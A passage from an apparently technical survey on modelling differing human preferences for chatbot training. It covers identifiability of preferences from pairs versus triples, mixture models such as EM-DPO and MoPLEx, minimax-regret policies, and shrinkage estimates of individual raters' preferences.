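| Average utilities | Covariances | Logit | Probit fitted to pairs | Probit fitted to choices among three |
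|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Plus or minus one | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Equal | Random | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Different | Random | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Different | Plus or minus one | 79% | 95% | 95% |

When the averages were equal, pairs were useless, as the theory predicts. When the averages differed, pairs did much better, and in one case they did as well as choices among three. With eight options, pairs supply 28 numbers for 34 unknowns, which can rule out many covariance matrices but can't identify a single one. The fitting procedure still returns a complete matrix, which can be misleading. In the simulations, the probit fitted to pairs produced correlations for populations that had none, and its results could depend on the starting point.

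On real data the gains were much smaller. The tests covered ratings of jokes and films and rankings of sushi, with several versions of most datasets. Fitting the probit to choices among three options instead of pairs raised its median accuracy by one to five percentage points. But in 14 of the 16 tests, this only matched the accuracy of the ordinary logit, to the nearest point. In one of the other two tests the probit was one point worse, and in the other it was two points better, 68% against 66%. The two-point gain came on the only dataset in which everyone had ranked every option. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues suggest that some options in these datasets are simply more popular than others, so a model of average preferences alone already predicts well.

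Many of the estimated correlations make sense. In Netflix data, *Spider-Man* and its sequel had a correlation of 0.56, while *Independence Day* and *Lost in Translation* had a correlation of −0.45. Others are harder to explain, such as 0.59 between *Little Women* and *City Slickers II* in another film dataset.

Correlations matter more to someone who can offer several options. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used each model to choose sushi menus that would maximize people's expected utility from their favourite item on the menu. The best two-item menu under the logit was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which are both popular but appeal to many of the same people. Under the probit fitted to choices among three, the best menu had sea urchin instead of fatty tuna. Some people love sea urchin and others hate it, and those who love it tend to be less keen on tuna. This menu included the favourite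 of more people in the test data.

The company would face the same choice if it released two versions of its chatbot. If it released only one, the correlations wouldn't matter, because under the probit the option with the higher average utility always wins more than half of its comparisons. Fatty tuna, for example, was the best one-item menu under every model.

### Three options with linear utilities

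The probit has a separate entry in Σ for every pair of options, which makes it unworkable when the options are all the replies a chatbot could write. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses linear utilities instead. People choose by the logit formula, and the aim is to learn how the weights in their utilities are distributed.

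The choices of people with exactly opposite weights cancel out in pairs, but not among three options. Suppose half of a population value reply A at 2, the other half value it at −2, and everyone values B and C at zero. Every pair splits evenly, but 42.5% choose A from the three (79% of those who like it and 6% of those who dislike it), compared with 33.3% if nobody had any preferences.

The same asymmetry reveals the spread of preferences more generally. If A has a small utility t and the other options have zero, the chance of choosing A is approximately

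with one other option: 1/2 + t/4

with two other options: 1/3 + 2t/9 + t²/27

Averaging over people turns t² into a second moment. It is missing from the first line because the logistic curve is symmetric around one half. The identification theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues rely on comes from Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), who prove that the whole distribution of weights is identifiable from one choice per person under four conditions:

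- Each choice has at least three options.
- The options' features can vary in every direction around zero, at least by small amounts.
- People's weights are unrelated to the options they see.
- The moments of the weights don't grow too fast. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify, but a lognormal distribution doesn't.

The theorem only requires each person to name a favourite. Unlike Gautier and Kitamura's result for pairs, it doesn't need enormous differences in features. But it assumes continuous variation, which the finite set of replies to any prompt can only approximate. The third condition is reasonable if the developer assigns prompts and replies at random. It probably fails on a site like Arena, where people write their own prompts and those who ask for code may want different things from those who ask for poems.

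Even when all the conditions hold, estimation can require many people. If half of a population value A at 0.5 and half at −0.5, A's share among three is 34.2%, compared with 33.3% if everyone valued it at 0, and it would take about 11,000 people for that difference to equal two standard errors. Finer details are harder to estimate. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) finds that under the conditions of Fox and colleagues, the share of people whose weight falls below a given value is only "irregularly" identified, meaning that no estimator's error can shrink as fast as one over the square root of the sample size. In some related problems, the error shrinks only as one over the logarithm of the sample size, so halving it could mean going from 1,000 people to a million.

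The subtitle of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, is also slightly too strong, because pairs are enough if no two people can have exactly opposite weights, as Gautier and Kitamura showed. A fixed lean towards one option also breaks the symmetry if everyone shares it. Suppose people favour whichever reply comes first by 1 unit. Two equal camps that value its content at 2 and −2 would together choose it 61% of the time, while people who don't care about the content would choose it 73% of the time. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) notes that a key condition in the argument of Fox and colleagues holds for most sizes of such a lean. A developer could measure the lean by showing people two identical replies, but would have to assume that it is the same for everyone.

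### An experiment with opposite personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues compared choices between two options with choices among three, using simulated people with three personality types. Two types had exactly opposite preferences and each made up 30% of the population, while the third made up the other 40%. The options were phrases such as "act wild and crazy", each with scores for personality traits. Each person answered one question.

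The method being tested estimated the types from the answers and trained one language model per type. For each type, the next table shows how often the best of these models ranked two phrases the way people of that type would.

| Type | One model for everyone | Types estimated from pairs | Types estimated from choices among three | True types known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53.2% | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
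| Its opposite | 51.2% | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third | 66.6% | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Choices among three options improved accuracy for the two opposite types, as the theory suggests, but it stayed much closer to chance than to the accuracy possible when types are known. Accuracy for the third type fell slightly. A simpler method that grouped people by the text they chose gained only about one point from the extra option. Part of the improvement may come from having more data, because choosing a favourite from three gives two comparisons.

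### When three is not enough

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even complete rankings of every three options cannot distinguish two populations. In the first population, half the people rank four replies A, B, C, D, and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C, and the other half rank them B, A, C, D.

| Replies ranked | First population | Second population |
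|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Half ABC, half BAC | Half ABC, half BAC |
| A, B, D | Half ABD, half BAD | Half ABD, half BAD |
| A, C, D | Half ACD, half ADC | Half ADC, half ACD |
| B, C, D | Half BCD, half BDC | Half BDC, half BCD |

The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B are the ones who prefer C to D. No set of three options contains both pairs, so rankings of three can't distinguish the populations. Asking for a favourite among all four wouldn't help, because A and B would each get half of the choices in both populations. A full ranking of all four would distinguish them, and so would asking each person two questions, A or B and then C or D.

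This is an instance of a general problem. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits Peter Fishburn with showing in 1998 that people's choices generally don't determine the distribution of their preferences. With only three options in total, the formula above gives the share of every ranking without any model of utility. With four or more options, the analyst needs either more informative answers or an assumption.

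The probit supplies an assumption. In a multivariate normal distribution, the covariance between two gaps depends only on the variances of other gaps:

covariance of (A − B) and (C − D) = ½ [var(A − D) + var(B − C) − var(A − C) − var(B − D)]

Rankings of three options determine all four variances up to a common scale, and therefore how the two preferences combine. But this works only if utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution. Both of the populations above give the same rankings of three, so a probit model would make the same prediction for both and be wrong about at least one.

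Linear utilities help in a different way, by letting a developer ask about new combinations of features. If A and B differ in length while C and D differ in tone, the developer can write replies that vary both, as the company did at the start of this section. The developer can't do this if people prefer C to D for reasons unrelated to any feature that can be added to A or B.

### The cost to the rater

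Comparing three 400-word replies means reading 1,200 words instead of 800. Choosing a favourite gives two comparisons and a full ranking gives three, so the reading per comparison falls from 800 words to 600 or 400. But the rater also has to keep three long replies in mind, and may skim or choose more carelessly. Neither set of experiments measured this effect, because Cherapanamjeri and colleagues constructed choices among three from existing ratings and rankings, and Chidambaram and colleagues simulated theirs.

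To get longer rankings without more work from raters, Li and colleagues have a language model write extra replies and place them below the ones the rater has already ranked. When they checked this order with scoring models, more than 81% of the extra replies scored lower. The extra replies may make a model easier to fit, but they give a developer no new information about the raters. Two populations that give the same rankings of three replies will still be indistinguishable after the developer adds the same replies to the bottom of each ranking.

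A developer could test whether raters handle three replies well by showing some people all three and others only two of them. Under any model in which people choose the reply with the highest utility, a reply's share among three can't be higher than its share against either rival alone. If, in large samples, a reply wins 30% of its comparisons with one rival but 35% of the choices among three, adding the third reply has changed how people answer.

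## Mixtures of preference types

A mixture model divides the population into K types and gives everyone of the same type the same utilities, whereas in the correlated probit model people's utilities follow a normal distribution. The analyst doesn't know each person's type, and has to estimate each type's utilities and share of the population from the answers alone.

Let π_k be the share of people who belong to type k. The probability of all the answers that one person gave is

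P(the person's answers) = Σ π_k × P_k(answer 1) × P_k(answer 2) × ...

where the sum runs over the types. The likelihood of a dataset is the product of these probabilities over everyone in it, and fitting the model means finding the shares and utilities that make it largest. The formula multiplies a person's answers together before averaging over types, because all of them come from the same type. In anonymous data every answer counts as a separate person, so the likelihood depends only on how often each option wins each comparison.

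### Three models of a type

For pairwise comparisons, each type usually follows a Bradley-Terry model, like the two groups in the earlier 80/20 population.

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. A person picks a favourite from all the options, then from those that remain, and so on. Each pick follows the logit formula, so an option's chance of being picked is proportional to its weight, which is the exponential of its utility. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, compare this to drawing balls from a bag, where some are more likely to come out than others. If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, the chance of the ranking ABC is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38.1%.

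The Mallows model has no utilities, only a central ranking for each type that people's own rankings scatter around:

P(ranking) = φ^d / Z

Here d is the number of pairs that the person orders differently from the central ranking, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. φ is between 0 and 1. When φ is near 0, almost everyone gives the central ranking, and when it is near 1, all rankings are about equally likely.

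| Ranking | Plackett-Luce, weights 4, 2 and 1 | Mallows, centre ABC, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| ACB | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| BAC | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| BCA | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| CAB | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| CBA | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The Plackett-Luce and Mallows models are similar here, but Plackett-Luce is more flexible. It can describe a type that finds A and B almost equally good and C far worse. A Mallows model cannot, because in it people are equally likely to swap any two neighbours in the central ranking.

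### When the answers determine the types

If two different sets of types could produce the same answers, we can't learn from the answers which set is correct. We also can't learn which type to call "type 1", but this is harmless because the labels are arbitrary.

One comparison per person is not always enough to identify a mixture of Mallows types. *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Awasthi, Sheffet and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which half the population scatters around one ranking and the other half scatters equally widely around its reverse. Every comparison then splits evenly, as it does for any two equal-sized groups with opposite weights, so no number of these comparisons can recover the two rankings. Awasthi and colleagues prove that full rankings always identify two Mallows types, however similar the types are, and that their method needs only questions about three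 options at a time, such as "what are your top three choices?"

Mao and Wu (2020) show in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* that we can also identify two types by linking two comparisons from each person's ranking. Suppose the types disagree about A and B, and ignore noise. We ask each person to choose between A and B and also between C and D. The first answer reveals the person's type, so the second reveals which of C and D that type prefers. Repeating this with other pairs in place of C and D recovers both rankings.

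Mao and Wu prove that K types need ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 1 linked comparisons, where the brackets mean rounding down. Two or three types need two comparisons, four to seven need three, and eight to fifteen need four.

Two answers per person aren't enough to identify a mixture of four types. Suppose everyone prefers A and B to C and D, and C and D to E and F, so people differ only in how they order the options within each pair. One population has four equally common types. One type prefers A to B, C to D and E to F, and the other three each reverse a different two of those preferences. A second population also has four equally common types, but three of them each reverse a different one of those preferences and the fourth reverses all three. If we ask each person about any two of the pairs, a quarter of people give each combination of answers in both populations. To tell the populations apart, we have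 to ask the same person about all three pairs, which shows whether they reverse an even number of preferences, as in the first population, or an odd number, as in the second.

Noise makes the extra types expensive. When φ is close to 1 and the types are equally common, the number of rankings needed is of order

(1/(1 − φ))^(2⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2)

Raising φ from 0.9 to 0.95 therefore multiplies the number of rankings needed by about 4 with one type, 16 with two or three types, and 64 with four to seven. The number of options matters much less, because the number of rankings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

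### How many options Plackett-Luce types need

Even complete rankings can fail to identify Plackett-Luce types if there are too few options. Zhao and colleagues prove that K types are not identifiable with 2K − 1 options or fewer. Their construction produces a simple example with two types and three options, in which everyone is indifferent between B and C and the types differ only in how often they put A first.

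| | Types | A first | A second | A last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 70% put A first 40% of the time, 30% put it first 80% of the time | 52% | 29.3% | 18.7% |
| Population 2 | 20% put A first 20% of the time, 80% put it first 60% of the time | 52% | 29.3% | 18.7% |

B and C are equally likely to come in either order, so only A's position in a ranking is informative, and that position has the same distribution in both populations. An analyst with a million complete rankings couldn't tell whether the people who prefer A most strongly make up 30% of the population or 80%.

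With four or more options, a mixture of two Plackett-Luce types is always identifiable. For more types, Zhao and colleagues prove that a mixture of K types over m options is generically identifiable if m is at least 6 and K is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋ factorial. Generically identifiable means identifiable except for a set of parameter values with zero volume. With ten options, for example, mixtures of up to 24 types are generically identifiable.

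These results apply to a 2008 study in which Gormley and Murphy fitted four types to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Four types need at least eight options to be strictly identifiable, and the generic identifiability theorem doesn't cover five options. A quite different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well.

### Two types from single comparisons

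When people fall into two Bradley-Terry types, one comparison per person can be enough to identify both types' utilities and their shares of the population. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise win rates generically identify these quantities when there are five or more options. With n options, each type has n − 1 free utilities, and the shares add one more unknown. Five is a natural threshold because four options give only 6 win rates for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 for 9.

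Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrite the equations as polynomials. They use algebra software to check one set of parameters and find exactly two solutions, which differ only in how the types are labeled. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this result to almost all sets of parameters.

This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs that anonymous single answers can't reveal average utility. Those proofs allow any population, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume that there are only two types and that both follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The data alone can't identify the types, so if the assumption is wrong, the inferred types will be wrong too.

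The theorem also has exceptions. Suppose half of a population value A and B at 1, the other half value both at −1, and everyone values the other options at 0. In another population, half value A at 1 and B at −1, and the other half do the reverse. Every comparison splits evenly in both populations, so the splits can't distinguish them. These exceptions don't contradict the theorem because they have zero volume in the space of possible populations. A population chosen at random will almost certainly not be one of them.

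But a random point can easily land close to the line, and with a finite sample that is nearly as bad as landing on it. Suppose one type values three replies at 2, 1 and 0, and the other values them at −2, −1 and 0. If 51% of the population belongs to the first type and 49% to the second, the first reply beats the second 50.5% of the time, the second beats the third 50.5% of the time, and the first beats the third 50.8% of the time. A population in which everyone has the same faint preferences could produce the same two 50.5% win rates, and its third win rate would be 50.9% instead of 50.8%. This difference would equal two standard errors only with about 1.1 million people per pair, or about 12,000 if the shares were 60% and 40%. A difference of two standard errors is only enough to suspect that there is more than one type, and working out what each type wants would take more data.

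### Expectation-maximisation

The usual way to fit a mixture is expectation-maximisation, or EM. If we knew everyone's type, we could fit a separate model to each type, and if we knew each type's preferences, we could guess who belongs to it. EM alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess at each type's share and preferences.
2. For each person, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, given their answers.
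3. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities. Then refit each type's preferences to everybody's answers, counting each person in proportion to their probability of belonging to that type.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the likelihood no longer rises.

Step 2 uses Bayes' rule:

P(type k given the answers) = π_k × P_k(answers) / Σ π_l × P_l(answers)

Suppose two types are equally common, and one chooses A with probability 0.8 while the other chooses it with probability 0.2. Someone who answers one question and picks A belongs to the A-leaning type with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. Someone who picks A three times out of three belongs to it with probability 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008), or 98.5%. With two As and a B, the probability is 80%, the same as after a single A. If we assign people to their most likely type after three answers, we get 89.6% of them right.

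Now suppose we have three answers each from an unlimited number of these people, but start EM with guesses of 0.6 and 0.4. In the first five rounds, EM raises the estimate for the A-leaning type to 0.66, 0.72, 0.77, 0.79 and 0.80. With only one answer each, EM would return the starting guesses as its estimates however many rounds it ran, because half of all the answers are A and types at 0.6 and 0.4 already fit that perfectly.

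A simpler approach assigns each person entirely to their most likely type and then refits the types. This exaggerates the differences between types, because it counts anyone who happened to answer like the other type as a member of that type. In the example with three answers per person, it would estimate the A-leaning type's probability of choosing A as 0.84 instead of 0.80, no matter how many people were surveyed.

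### Bad starting points

EM can also get stuck, depending on where it starts. If both types start at 0.5, everyone is equally likely to belong to either, so both types get the same update and never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues warn that their own method is sensitive to its starting point, and they start it from groups found by a simpler clustering algorithm.

The company with the chatbot could run into a subtler version. Suppose its population has four equal groups, one for each combination of tastes in length and tone, and everyone answers each question twice, always consistently. If the company fits only two types, the best fit divides people by one taste and treats both types as indifferent about the other. Dividing people by length fits exactly as well as dividing them by tone, so the company might conclude from one run of EM that people disagree about length, and from another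 that they disagree about tone.

Running EM from many starting points and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood helps, but doesn't guarantee the best solution. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this problem for two Mallows types by matching statistics instead of searching. In one Mallows type, the chance that an option comes first shrinks by a factor of φ with each place it drops in the central ranking. They record how often each option comes first and how often each set of three takes the top three places. They then separate the two types with tensor decomposition, which splits a three-dimensional table into simple parts. Zhao and colleagues do something similar for two Plackett-Luce types. In simulations, their method was much faster than EM and about as accurate.

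### Grouping people by net wins

Another approach is to sort people into groups before fitting any preferences. This is difficult when two people have rarely answered the same questions. With 100 options there are 4,950 possible comparisons, and each person will leave most of them unanswered.

*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) summarises each person by net wins, the number of times they chose each option minus the times they rejected it. Suppose one person picks A over B, A over C and D over B, which gives net wins of 2 for A, −2 for B, −1 for C and 1 for D. Another picks A over D and C over B, which gives 1 for A, −1 for B, 1 for C and −1 for D. They answered no question in common, but their net wins show that both lean towards A and away from B.

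This works because the logistic curve is fairly straight over moderate utility gaps, so adding up wins and losses preserves most of the difference between types. It also removes most of the noise. With 100 options, the noise falls about tenfold while the distance between types stays roughly the same. Wu and colleagues then group people whose net wins are close and fit a Bradley-Terry model to each group, using separate parts of the data for the two steps. They prove that putting a few people in the wrong group doesn't ruin the estimates.

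With m options and n people who belong to r equally common types, the method finds accurate utilities for most people if each type supplies on the order of

r × max(m, n) × log m × log² n

comparisons. If there are at least as many people as options, that is r² × log m × log² n per person, so doubling the number of types quadruples the number of answers each person has to give. The constants are large. For three types, 1,000 people and 1,000 options, the clustering theorem would require more comparisons per person than there are pairs of options. The bound is a guide to how the requirement grows, and it offers no assurance about people who answer three or four questions.

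### One language model per type

Chidambaram and colleagues train chatbots with an EM method called EM-DPO, which keeps one copy of a language model for each type of rater. In each round, it uses the DPO formula to calculate how likely each copy is to have given a rater's answers, and from these likelihoods it calculates the probability that the rater belongs to each type. It then trains every copy on all the answers, weighted by those probabilities. The method assumes that the prompts a rater sees are unrelated to the rater's type.

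In the personality experiment, each simulated person answered one question. In another experiment, 1,500 simulated people each answered 32 questions from international opinion surveys. Each person belonged to one of four countries and answered at random according to that country's poll results. The table shows how often the best of the trained models for each country agreed with people from that country.

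| Country | Share of people | One model for everyone | EM-DPO | Countries known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia | 20% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 30% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 35% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO helped most with Britain, the smallest group, but the average gain over a single model was only half a percentage point. Even when the countries were known, the gain was one point. These small gains reflect the limits of the test as much as those of the method, because national poll results overlap a lot. The simulation also leaves out disagreement within a country that carries over from one question to the next, which a mixture of types should be able to find.

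### Choosing one policy for several types

A developer may have to release a single chatbot even after finding several types. For each type, Chidambaram and colleagues define a policy's regret as

regret = (the type's average utility under its own best policy) − (its average utility under this policy)

The next step is to find the policy whose largest regret for any type is as small as possible. Suppose one type values replies A, B and C at 10, 7 and 0, and another values them at 0, 1 and 2. Giving everyone A causes regrets of 0 and 2 for the first and second types, B causes 3 and 1, and C causes 10 and 0. If the developer has to choose one of the three, A has the smallest maximum regret.

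The earlier method MaxMin-RLHF uses another rule, which maximises the utility of whichever type is worst off. In this example the rule picks B, because the lowest utility is 1 with B and 0 with either of the others. But the choice depends on the overall level of each type's utilities, which comparisons don't determine. Adding 20 to all of the second type's utilities would make the rule pick A. Regret avoids this problem because it depends only on differences between a type's utilities. Like average utility, though, it can overstate how much very consistent people would lose.

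Chidambaram and colleagues find the policy by starting with equal weights on the types, then repeatedly training a model on the weighted answers and raising the weights of the types with the most regret. In the survey experiment, the largest regret was 1.73 with this method, compared with 3.18 for one model trained on everyone and 3.54 for picking one of the types' models at random. In the personality experiment, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26, in the same order.

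These regrets come from the fitted models, so the rule protects only the types that EM has found. If EM merges a minority into a larger type, the rule doesn't consider the minority's regret separately. The rule also ignores the size of each type, so a spurious type fitted to a few odd answers can influence the final policy as much as a type with half the population.

### Experiments with longer rankings

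MoPLEx, a method from Li and colleagues, fits Plackett-Luce types to rankings of several replies. With K types and m replies, each training step would normally run K × m replies through a language model. MoPLEx runs only a few and estimates the scores of the others from how the model's output changes with its input. This cut running time by up to half and memory use by up to two-thirds.

Li and colleagues first used artificial data to test how much ranking length matters. Each reply was a list of K numbers, and each preference type ranked replies by a different number in the list. When people compared only two replies, the method assigned them to one of three or four types no better than chance, even with 100,000 comparisons. With rankings of more than 2K replies, it recovered the types.

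Part of this failure would remain even if the types were known. If the numbers in each list are unrelated, someone who knew every type's preferences could place only about 58% of people correctly among three types from one comparison each, and 47% among four, because several types would often give the same answer. Longer rankings help with both problems because they provide more information about what the types are and who belongs to them.

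Li and colleagues explain the results by applying the 2K − 1 limit from Zhao and colleagues to the number of replies in each ranking. The original theorem is about the total number of options, and it shows only that some populations are indistinguishable. Zhang and colleagues proved that pairwise comparisons covering at least five options can generically identify two types.

The main tests used two datasets, UltraFeedback and Persona. In UltraFeedback, the four "types" were criteria for judging replies, such as honesty and helpfulness. Li and colleagues kept only cases where the criteria led to different rankings. In Persona, the types were 12 demographic profiles, and each item was a single comparison.

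| Method | UltraFeedback: correct type | UltraFeedback: correct order | Persona: correct type | Persona: correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model (DPO) | – | 58.2% | – | 57.7% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 59.3% | 18.3% | 49.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 76.4% |

On Persona, EM-DPO predicted preferences less well than a single model for everyone, so splitting people into the wrong types can be worse than not splitting them at all.

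The 57.1% for MoPLEx is surprisingly high. A comparison has only two answers, so for each question, a method can predict at most two of the 12 profiles, one for each answer. If the profiles are equally common and the questions are unrelated to them, no method can be right more than a sixth of the time. The prompts or replies in Persona probably reveal the profile, which would make the result a poor guide to ordinary data, where raters of every type see the same kinds of questions.

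On UltraFeedback, using only one preference type lowered the accuracy of the predicted order the most, by 9.5 points. Leaving out the extra machine-written replies at the bottom of each ranking lowered it by 4.3 points, and breaking the rankings into pairs lowered it by 3.4. The version with pairs still scored 12 points higher than EM-DPO, so ranking length explains only part of the full method's lead.

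Li and colleagues also prove that adding such replies makes the types identifiable. But the proof relies on how often each added reply would come first, which can't be estimated from the data because the method always puts the added replies last.

### Small minorities

A small type is harder to find because it takes more evidence to show that someone probably belongs to it. Suppose the type that leans towards B makes up 5% of the population instead of half. Someone who picks B once then has only a 17% chance of belonging to it. Three Bs out of three raise this to 77%, but two Bs and an A leave it at 17%. Only about half of the minority will give three Bs. If we assign people to their most likely type, we will put the rest of the minority in the majority type.

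Summed across people, the membership probabilities give the right total for each type if the model already has the right types. But EM may never find a small type. When the model has too few types, EM can often raise the likelihood more by splitting a large group in two than by giving a small group its own type. The guarantees from Awasthi and colleagues and from Mao and Wu both require more data as the smallest type shrinks.

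### Choosing the number of types

Adding types never worsens the best fit to the original data, so an analyst must choose the number of types, K, using other data. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest collecting many answers from a small but varied group of people and choosing the K that predicts those answers best. In their experiments, accuracy showed no trend as K changed, so they relied instead on how strongly the models favoured the preferred answers. This measure levelled off at four types in both datasets. Four was correct for the data from four countries, but the personality data had only three types.

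On Persona, MoPLEx's accuracy rose from 65.2% with four types to 69.6% with eight and 76.4% with 12, the true number. With 16 types it was 76.7%, so the four extra types did little harm, but a developer who chose the number of types by accuracy alone would have picked 16.

Memory use in EM-DPO also grows in proportion to the number of types, K, and a larger K leaves fewer people from whom to learn each type. A developer might reasonably stop at the number of chatbots it is willing to maintain, as long as it doesn't treat that as the number of preference types in the population.

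### Are the types real groups?

A mixture model always returns types, whether or not the population has any. Suppose people's chances of choosing A are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If each person answers the question three times, a quarter of people choose A three times, a quarter twice, a quarter once and a quarter never. Two equally large types that choose A 78.9% and 21.1% of the time would produce the same distribution. The mixture would therefore fit perfectly, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the population is polarised.

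A fourth answer from each person would begin to distinguish the two explanations. With an even spread, 20% of people would choose A exactly twice out of four, compared with 16.7% if there were two types. However, adding a third type could also produce the 20% figure.

Chidambaram and colleagues accept that real preferences probably lie on a continuous spectrum, but they defend types as a standard approximation in psychology, economics and recommender systems that is easier to interpret and needs less data. This is a good defence if the aim is to choose a few versions of a chatbot to release. Two versions aimed at the 78.9% and 21.1% types would suit an evenly spread population reasonably well, even though hardly anyone matches either type exactly.

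The defence is weaker if the developer names the types and treats them as communities. Li and colleagues warn that their method could learn spurious links between preferences and demographic groups. For example, if a type contains more older people, the developer may start giving every older user the replies that this type prefers, even though many older people belong to other types.

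## Estimating the spread of preferences from short individual records

A company can measure how much people differ without first sorting them into types. Suppose it asks each person to choose between two styles of reply, A and B, several times, and let p be a person's chance of choosing A. If p is 0.8 for half of the people and 0.2 for the other half, the average is 0.5. Everyone is 0.3 away from that average, so the variance of p is 0.3², or 0.09.

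The company can't observe p, only how many times each person chose A in four answers. The table compares this divided population with one where everyone's p is 0.5.

| Times a person chose A | Half at 0.8, half at 0.2 | Everyone at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6% | 6.25% |
| 1 | 21.8% | 25% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 21.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 20.6% | 6.25% |

In the divided population, a fifth of people choose A all four times, although nobody's true chance of choosing it is above 80%. In the other population, everyone has the same chance of choosing A, but one person in eight still gives the same answer all four times.

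The obvious estimate of a person's p is the raw share of their answers that were A. With t answers per person,

variance of the raw shares = variance of p + (average of p(1 − p)) / t

The last term comes from chance variation in each person's few answers. It makes the variance 0.09 + 0.16/4 = 0.13 in the divided population and 0 + 0.25/4 = 0.0625 in the uniform one. A histogram of raw shares therefore exaggerates how much people differ. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce this excess, because it depends on the number of answers per person.

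The same problem can affect published comparisons of individuals. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. These personal rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking, which the researchers took as strong evidence that one leaderboard fails most users. But the users had about 59 queries each, spread over 20 chatbots, or roughly six comparisons per chatbot. When the researchers applied Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, to the same votes, the average correlation was 0.43, so the difference must come from the methods. To show how much of the divergence is real, they would need to estimate the correlation that 115 people with identical preferences would produce from equally short records.

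### Two answers per person reveal the variance

With one answer per person, the spread of p is invisible, because the raw shares have a variance of 0.25 in both populations.

Now suppose everyone answers twice. In the divided population, 34% of people choose A both times, compared with 25% in the uniform one. Someone with chance p chooses A twice with probability p², so the share of people who do so is the average of p². Subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance:

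0.34 − 0.5² = 0.09

This is also the covariance between a person's first and second answers. In the uniform population it is 0.25 − 0.25, or zero.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates the idea with coins. If we toss many coins twice each and the four possible results are equally common, nearly all of the coins must be close to fair. We should then estimate that a coin that landed heads twice has about a 50% chance of heads, rather than the 100% we would estimate from its own two tosses.

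When each person gives more than two answers, the company can use every pair of that person's answers. Someone who chose A three times out of four supplies six pairs, and both answers are A in three of them, so that person counts as 0.5 towards the average of p².

Measuring the variance of p makes the estimate of the overall share of A only slightly less precise. If the company can pay for 10,000 answers, asking 10,000 people once would give that share a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Asking 5,000 people twice would raise the standard error to 0.58 points in the divided population, but would also estimate the variance of p with a standard error of about 0.003.

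The calculation assumes that a person's answers are independent once we know their p. If everyone had a p of 0.5 but half remembered and repeated their first answer, the covariance would be 0.125. The company would think this population was more divided than the one at 0.8 and 0.2.

Estimating the variance between people also requires many people, however many answers each gives. In the human evaluation in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each judged the same 20 pairs of stories in a matchup between AI models. The analysis gave every annotator and every pair its own tendency to favour one model. In 12 of 18 analyses, the tendencies varied more between annotators than between pairs. That suggests real differences between readers, but seven people are too few to show how large those differences are in a wider population. Even if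 we knew each annotator's tendency exactly and the tendencies followed a bell curve, a 95% interval for their variance would run from about 0.4 to 4.8 times the estimate.

### Shrinking each person's estimate

Once the company has estimated the variance of p, it can improve its estimate for each person by moving it towards the average:

estimate = ω × raw share + (1 − ω) × population average

ω = variance of p / (variance of p + variance due to luck)

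In the divided population, ω is 0.09/0.13, or 0.69, so someone who chose A four times out of four gets an estimate of 0.85 instead of 1. This adjustment is the same as adding about 1.8 imaginary answers to each person's record, half for A and half for B. It reduces the average squared error from 0.040 to 0.028. With more answers per person, ω rises towards 1 and the imaginary answers matter less.

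Statisticians call this kind of partial pooling empirical Bayes. The analyst treats the distribution of p, estimated from everyone's answers, as a prior and combines it with each person's answers by Bayes' rule. Models with this structure are hierarchical, and a fully Bayesian version also allows for uncertainty about the population's average and variance.

Shrinkage can help even if there is no population distribution. Morris and Lysy (2012) recount in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* that Charles Stein showed in 1955 how to improve on separate averages from three or more normal populations. Suitable shrinkage lowers the total expected squared error whatever the true values are, although the error for some individual populations can rise.

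### Why good estimates of individuals give a poor histogram

The shrunk estimates have a variance of 0.69² × 0.13, or about 0.062, which is well below the true 0.09. A histogram of them therefore makes people look too similar. The missing 0.028 is the company's remaining uncertainty about where each person really is:

variance of p = variance of the best estimates + average remaining uncertainty

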